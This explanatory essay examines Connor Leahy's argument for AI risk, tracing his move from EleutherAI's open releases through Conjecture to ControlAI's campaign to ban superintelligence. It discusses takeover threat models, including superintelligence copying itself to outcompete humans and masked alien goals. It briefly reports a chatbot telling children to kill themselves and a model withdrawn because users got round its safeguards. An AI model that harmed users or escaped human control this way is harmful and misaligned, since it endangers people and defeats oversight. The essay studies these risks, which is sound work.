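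Releasing models publicly did help research. One study found that GPT-J did much better on sums that appeared often in the Pile, its training data. This suggests that the model was partly recalling answers instead of calculating them, which matters for the claim that larger models learn general rules. Nobody outside OpenAI could run the same test on GPT-3, because its training data was secret. Black and colleagues also listed seven works that earlier public releases had made possible. These covered the limits and ethics of language models, including how much training text a model memorises. EleutherAI's models can't account for all seven, since one dates from 2020, before the group had released any.

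Trazzi weighed the harms and benefits of EleutherAI's work, using the damage done by publishing the GPT-3 paper as the unit. He estimated the total effect at between one unit of harm and 3.3 units of benefit. He got this range by adding the endpoints of his separate guesses, which he admitted is not how probability works.

In his breakdown, the Pile and GPT-J together come to somewhere between 0.8 units of harm and 0.1 of benefit. He attributes nearly all the benefit to people who moved into alignment work, including four of the group's five core members, and to machine-learning researchers who became interested in alignment through EleutherAI. EleutherAI's 2021 defence relied instead on what researchers could do with the models.

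## How does the belief bear on Leahy's later urgency about AI risk?

Leahy's belief in scaling explains why he thinks superintelligence could come soon, and from almost any rich developer. His view that nobody could control it rests on a separate claim, that people don't understand the networks they train. He had publicly voiced his alarm by November 2020, and it has changed little since. But his proposed remedy has changed from open models to alignment research, then to a pause in training, and now to a ban on developing superintelligence.

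### From scaling to urgency

Leahy's statements since 2022 add up to an argument with five steps:

1. Developers have a recipe for making AI more capable, which is to train networks on more data with more compute.
2. The recipe mostly takes money and chips, so many companies and countries can race to follow it.
3. Nobody can predict what the next system will be able to do.
4. Nobody understands trained networks well enough to control one that is more capable than people.
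5. Solving alignment will take much longer than building such a system.

In 2026, Leahy explained how GPT-2 gained its abilities to the host Joel Beasley on Modern CTO's *Confronting Plummeting Birth Rates & Banning Superintelligence with Connor Leahy*. Older AI systems had made sense to him, since a program that plays Go learns by playing Go. But GPT-2's developers fed it text of every kind, and with more text and compute it learned to write sentences, then simple stories, then metaphors. Leahy remembered thinking "This is it" in the summer of 2019, a year before GPT-3, which he said in 2021 had made his jaw drop. Because he was recalling his reaction to GPT-2 seven years later, we can't tell from his account which model did more to persuade him.

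The second step repeats part of EleutherAI's case for open release. In a 2022 interview Leahy compared the GPT-3 paper to the nuclear bomb, whose only secret, he said, was that it was possible. In 2021 this idea was a reason to think that publishing a copy of GPT-3 was fairly harmless. It is also alarming, because if the method is public, one careful laboratory cannot stop another from going ahead.

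On the third step, Beasley asked how many billions of parameters separate ordinary AI from superintelligence. Leahy replied that nobody knows, and that this is why the technology is dangerous. He compared AI developers to people driving in thick fog who know there is a cliff somewhere ahead and can either slow to a crawl or pull over. Scaling laws are little help in answering Beasley's question because they predict a model's loss, not its abilities.

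Leahy also expects the abilities to arrive abruptly, as he said in a December 2022 debate with Rohin Shah, a DeepMind safety researcher who was less pessimistic about AI risk. This matters because if abilities grow gradually, developers may learn to control each system before they build a more capable one, but a sudden jump would give them no such practice.

For the fourth step, Leahy told Modern CTO that AI is "more like grown rather than written". Engineers don't write the rules that a trained network follows. (The blurb for a March interview, The Peter McCormack Show's *AI is MUTATING* (2026), uses the same image.) Leahy said that when ChatGPT has told children to kill themselves, nobody at OpenAI had instructed it to, and the engineers didn't know how to stop it. He also cited an estimate by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that researchers understand perhaps 3% of what happens inside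 their networks. The figure is secondhand, and it's unclear what it is 3% of.

These examples show that developers cannot fully control their chatbots, but not that a superintelligent system would turn against people. To reach that conclusion, Leahy added that software is easy to copy, so one superintelligence would soon become millions or billions, able to outcompete humans in business, politics and war. He also assumed that these systems would not have people's interests at heart. The rest of his argument depends on that assumption, and he gave Beasley little argument for it beyond the failures of current models.

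In 2023 Leahy said that training chatbots on people's ratings of their answers, the usual way of making them behave, puts a smiling mask on something alien. He thought it would not become less alien as it became more powerful. If he is right, scaling will not fix the problem.

*Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) considers the opposite possibility, that safety will improve with resources just as other abilities do. It partly accepts this, because people will pay for safety once they use AI agents for important work, but concludes that markets, institutions and technical safety research adapt too slowly for anyone to count on it. This concern about timing is close to Leahy's, though the writer is more hopeful about what extra resources can do.

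In 2022 Leahy said that researchers would certainly solve alignment if they had a hundred years. He doubted that they could do it in five, with almost nobody working on the problem and no safe way to test a solution. He thought even a 30% chance of such a short deadline was enough to justify acting on it. By 2026 he was telling Beasley that alignment might take the best mathematicians, scientists and philosophers three generations. These are guesses, but they show that scaling contributes the deadline to his argument. Someone who agreed with Leahy about everything else but expected AGI in 2150 would have little reason to hurry.

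### How much survives if scaling is not enough

Reinforcement learning contributed a lot to the leading systems of late 2026, and better pretraining methods probably did too. This weakens the first two steps somewhat, because if a developer needs know-how as well as chips, fewer can join the race and the rest will fall further behind. But two or three well-funded laboratories are enough for a race.

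The steps about prediction and control don't depend on scaling, because any method that produces capable networks without an explanation of how they work leaves both problems in place. Progress may even be harder to forecast if it depends on new ideas rather than bigger budgets.

The last step needs fast progress, but not necessarily from larger models. On Modern CTO, Leahy pointed to AI that builds AI. The major companies want systems good enough at coding and research to create the next generation without human help. If that sets off an intelligence explosion, superintelligence could come quickly even if larger models by themselves bring diminishing returns.

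A reliable way to control superintelligence would weaken Leahy's case far more than a failure of scaling would. In *AI Whistleblower WARNS They Are Not Telling You What's Coming* (Ashby, 2026), the host summarizes Leahy as arguing that any nation that builds superintelligence will be destroyed, so it doesn't matter who builds it first. That is true only if nobody can control it. If one country could, then coming second would be dangerous, and a public recipe that takes only money and chips would be a reason to build faster.

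### From open models to closed research

Leahy co-founded Conjecture in March 2022, partly out of frustration. He said EleutherAI's volunteers were brilliant, but it was hard to get them to fix bugs or collect data. The new company also kept its research private by default. Leahy compared this precaution to wearing a seat belt, because someone trying to make a network safer might accidentally find a trick that makes it five times more efficient.

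This looks like a reversal of EleutherAI's openness, but Leahy denied that the group had ever wanted to publish everything. He said it had made at least two discoveries about AI capabilities before anyone else and kept them secret. One, which EleutherAI later published, was chain-of-thought prompting, in which a user gets a model to write out its reasoning before it answers.

He was less certain about the models. In the same 2022 interview he said twice that releasing GPT-J "may have been a mistake", though on balance he did not think it was. He noted that David Bau's laboratory had used GPT-J in a paper on editing what a model knows, and that the safety group Redwood had worked with the GPT-Neo models. He also said the practical knowledge he gained at EleutherAI had helped him set up Conjecture. But he strongly disagreed with newer open-source groups that released models as a matter of principle.

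Leahy rejected the charge that EleutherAI had sped up the field by drawing attention to scaling. He said that everyone at OpenAI, Google Brain and DeepMind already knew about it, and that only alignment researchers had been slow to notice. This defence is fair for the leading laboratories but weaker for the smaller developers who trained their models on EleutherAI's data. He conceded that he might have been wrong but did not express regret. On Modern CTO four years later, he talked about GPT-2 and his move into politics but did not return to the question.

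Conjecture began by trying many approaches at once, including interpretability. In 2022 Leahy called it completely wrong to think of networks as black boxes, because they contained a lot of structure that researchers could study. By 2023 he was arguing that interpretability research would probably be dangerous on balance unless something changed. In 2026 he said that nobody understands these networks. This is consistent with his 2022 view, since networks can contain structure that nobody has decoded, but he had clearly lost much of his earlier hope.

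By then Conjecture had a new plan, proposed in *Cognitive Emulation* (2023), to build "predictably boundable systems, not directly aligned AGIs", meaning systems whose limits people could know in advance. The company thought this would be much easier than full alignment and a useful step towards it. Most developers train a single network to go straight from a question to an answer, which the post calls "Magical". Conjecture wanted to break each task into small steps that resemble human thinking. A company web page, also called *Cognitive Emulation*, promised that users would be able to read how a system solved a problem, edit the process and correct its errors.

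The plan directly answered the fourth step of Leahy's argument, because it aimed for useful AI that people could understand. Yet Conjecture was also training its own large language models as the plan's foundation. Users could presumably read what passed between the steps but not what happened inside the model carrying out each one. Leahy discussed the proposal on Clearer Thinking's *Will AI destroy civilization in the near future?* (2023). The episode's list of questions includes whether anyone could build a system as intelligent as a human but no smarter. If a readable system can be improved as easily as any other, it would stay at human level only if its makers chose to stop improving it.

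Conjecture withheld most of the technical details because Leahy believed other developers were racing to build the most powerful AI they could. This prevented outsiders from checking the work, and one reader of *Cognitive Emulation* complained that the post gave too little information to judge the idea. In Conjecture's *2 Years*, from February 2024, Leahy said the idea had emerged after "many months of dead ends" and that the company was now "all in" on it.

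Other critics doubted Conjecture itself. In 2023, one group advised alignment researchers not to take jobs there, and noted that the company's programme for training independent researchers had apparently failed. A defender, who had never worked at Conjecture, replied that such advice needed very strong evidence and that some of the criticism was out of date. Another researcher was unconvinced by the group's attacks on Leahy's character, but thought only a few of Conjecture's publications had been as good as expected.

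In March 2026 Leahy announced in a retrospective that Conjecture was closing. He became US director of ControlAI, a nonprofit he had already been advising.

### From a pause to a ban

Leahy had campaigned for limits on AI while still running Conjecture. In March 2023 he signed an open letter asking all laboratories to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. That autumn, around the time of the British government's AI Safety Summit, he worked with ControlAI to press for a pause on developing AGI. In 2024 he and four co-authors, including Andrea Miotti of ControlAI, published *The Compendium*, a collection of their arguments about the race to AGI and how to avoid catastrophe.

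Leahy also came to think worse of the companies. In 2022 he described people working on AGI as overwhelmingly reasonable and was glad that Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, answered his messages. In 2026 he told Beasley that "these companies do not care about safety or security", although he still thought most of their engineers were normal people who meant no harm. If he has given up on persuading the companies, he has an obvious reason to turn to governments.

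In *Superintelligent AI*, ControlAI calls for governments to prohibit the development of superintelligent AI. On Modern CTO, Leahy described such a ban in more detail. He would make it a crime to try to build superintelligence, even unsuccessfully, just as it is a crime to try to build a nuclear bomb. Governments would also regulate the steps toward superintelligence, above all AI that builds AI. The United States and China would each verify that the other was keeping to the ban. He was willing to relax the rules as researchers came to understand intelligence better.

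Leahy also connects the ban to alignment research. PulseAugur's *Researchers argue safe ASI requires a global ban on its development* lists one of his posts under the title "You can only build safe ASI if ASI is globally banned", where ASI stands for artificial superintelligence. The title fits his view that the research would take generations, longer than any developer in a race could wait.

Beasley raised the obvious difficulty of how to ban something when nobody knows where it begins. ControlAI borrowed its definition from a bill by Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, which in Leahy's paraphrase covers autonomous software that could threaten the existence of the US government. He agreed that this was very broad and said it had to be, because nobody knows where the line is. But a developer would need to know before training a system whether it would cross the line, and Leahy himself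 argues that nobody can predict this. The rules on earlier steps are therefore the more practical part of his plan, because an inspector can find out whether a company is letting AI design its successor.

If superintelligence takes enormous numbers of chips, the ban Leahy wants is easier to enforce in one respect, because inspectors can look for the data centres that hold them. Better training methods would reduce that advantage, so if progress depended less on scale, Leahy's warning could still hold while the ban became harder to enforce.

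On 3 September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced a bill that would permanently ban superintelligence and pause the development of advanced AI until a new regulator had written safety rules (Office of Senator Bernie Sanders, *Sanders, Casar to Introduce Legislation to Ban Artificial Superintelligence*). The summary in *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, also from Sanders' office, defines superintelligence partly as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance "across a broad range of domains or tasks".

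The bill's definition is much broader than Leahy's description of systems "vastly more competent than humans on almost all relevant tasks". A court could plausibly decide that it covers some models already on sale. Leahy says he does not want to ban most AI, and he complains that companies answer warnings about superintelligence by asking whether he is against AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting protein shapes. That question would be harder to dismiss under a definition as broad as the bill's.

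He also answered the objection that a strict safety standard would rule out every model. As Leahy told it, the White House had recently taken the AI model Fable offline because users could get around its safeguards. Technologists protested in an open letter that this was unfair, since all models have the same weakness and nobody knows how to remove it. Leahy thought that was an excellent reason to keep such products off the market. His reply is a good answer to anyone who thinks the models are safe, but the technologists were complaining about fairness, and removing one model while similar ones stay on sale does not make the public much safer.

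Beasley expected Congress to act only after a disaster on the scale of the September 11 attacks. Leahy disagreed, saying that there had already been many warnings and that a shock changes policy only if campaigners have done 99% of the work beforehand. He cited the American civil rights movement, which organised for decades before its famous moments. *Governments Must Prohibit Superintelligent AI While We Still Can* (Miotti, 2026) likewise urged governments to act now instead of waiting for another warning.

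Leahy said that more than 90% of the members of Congress, staff and others he talked to had heard little or nothing about superintelligence, and that over 80% left a half-hour meeting worried and asking what to do. These figures are his own impressions of people who had agreed to see him. Many who share the worry may still prefer regulation to a ban.
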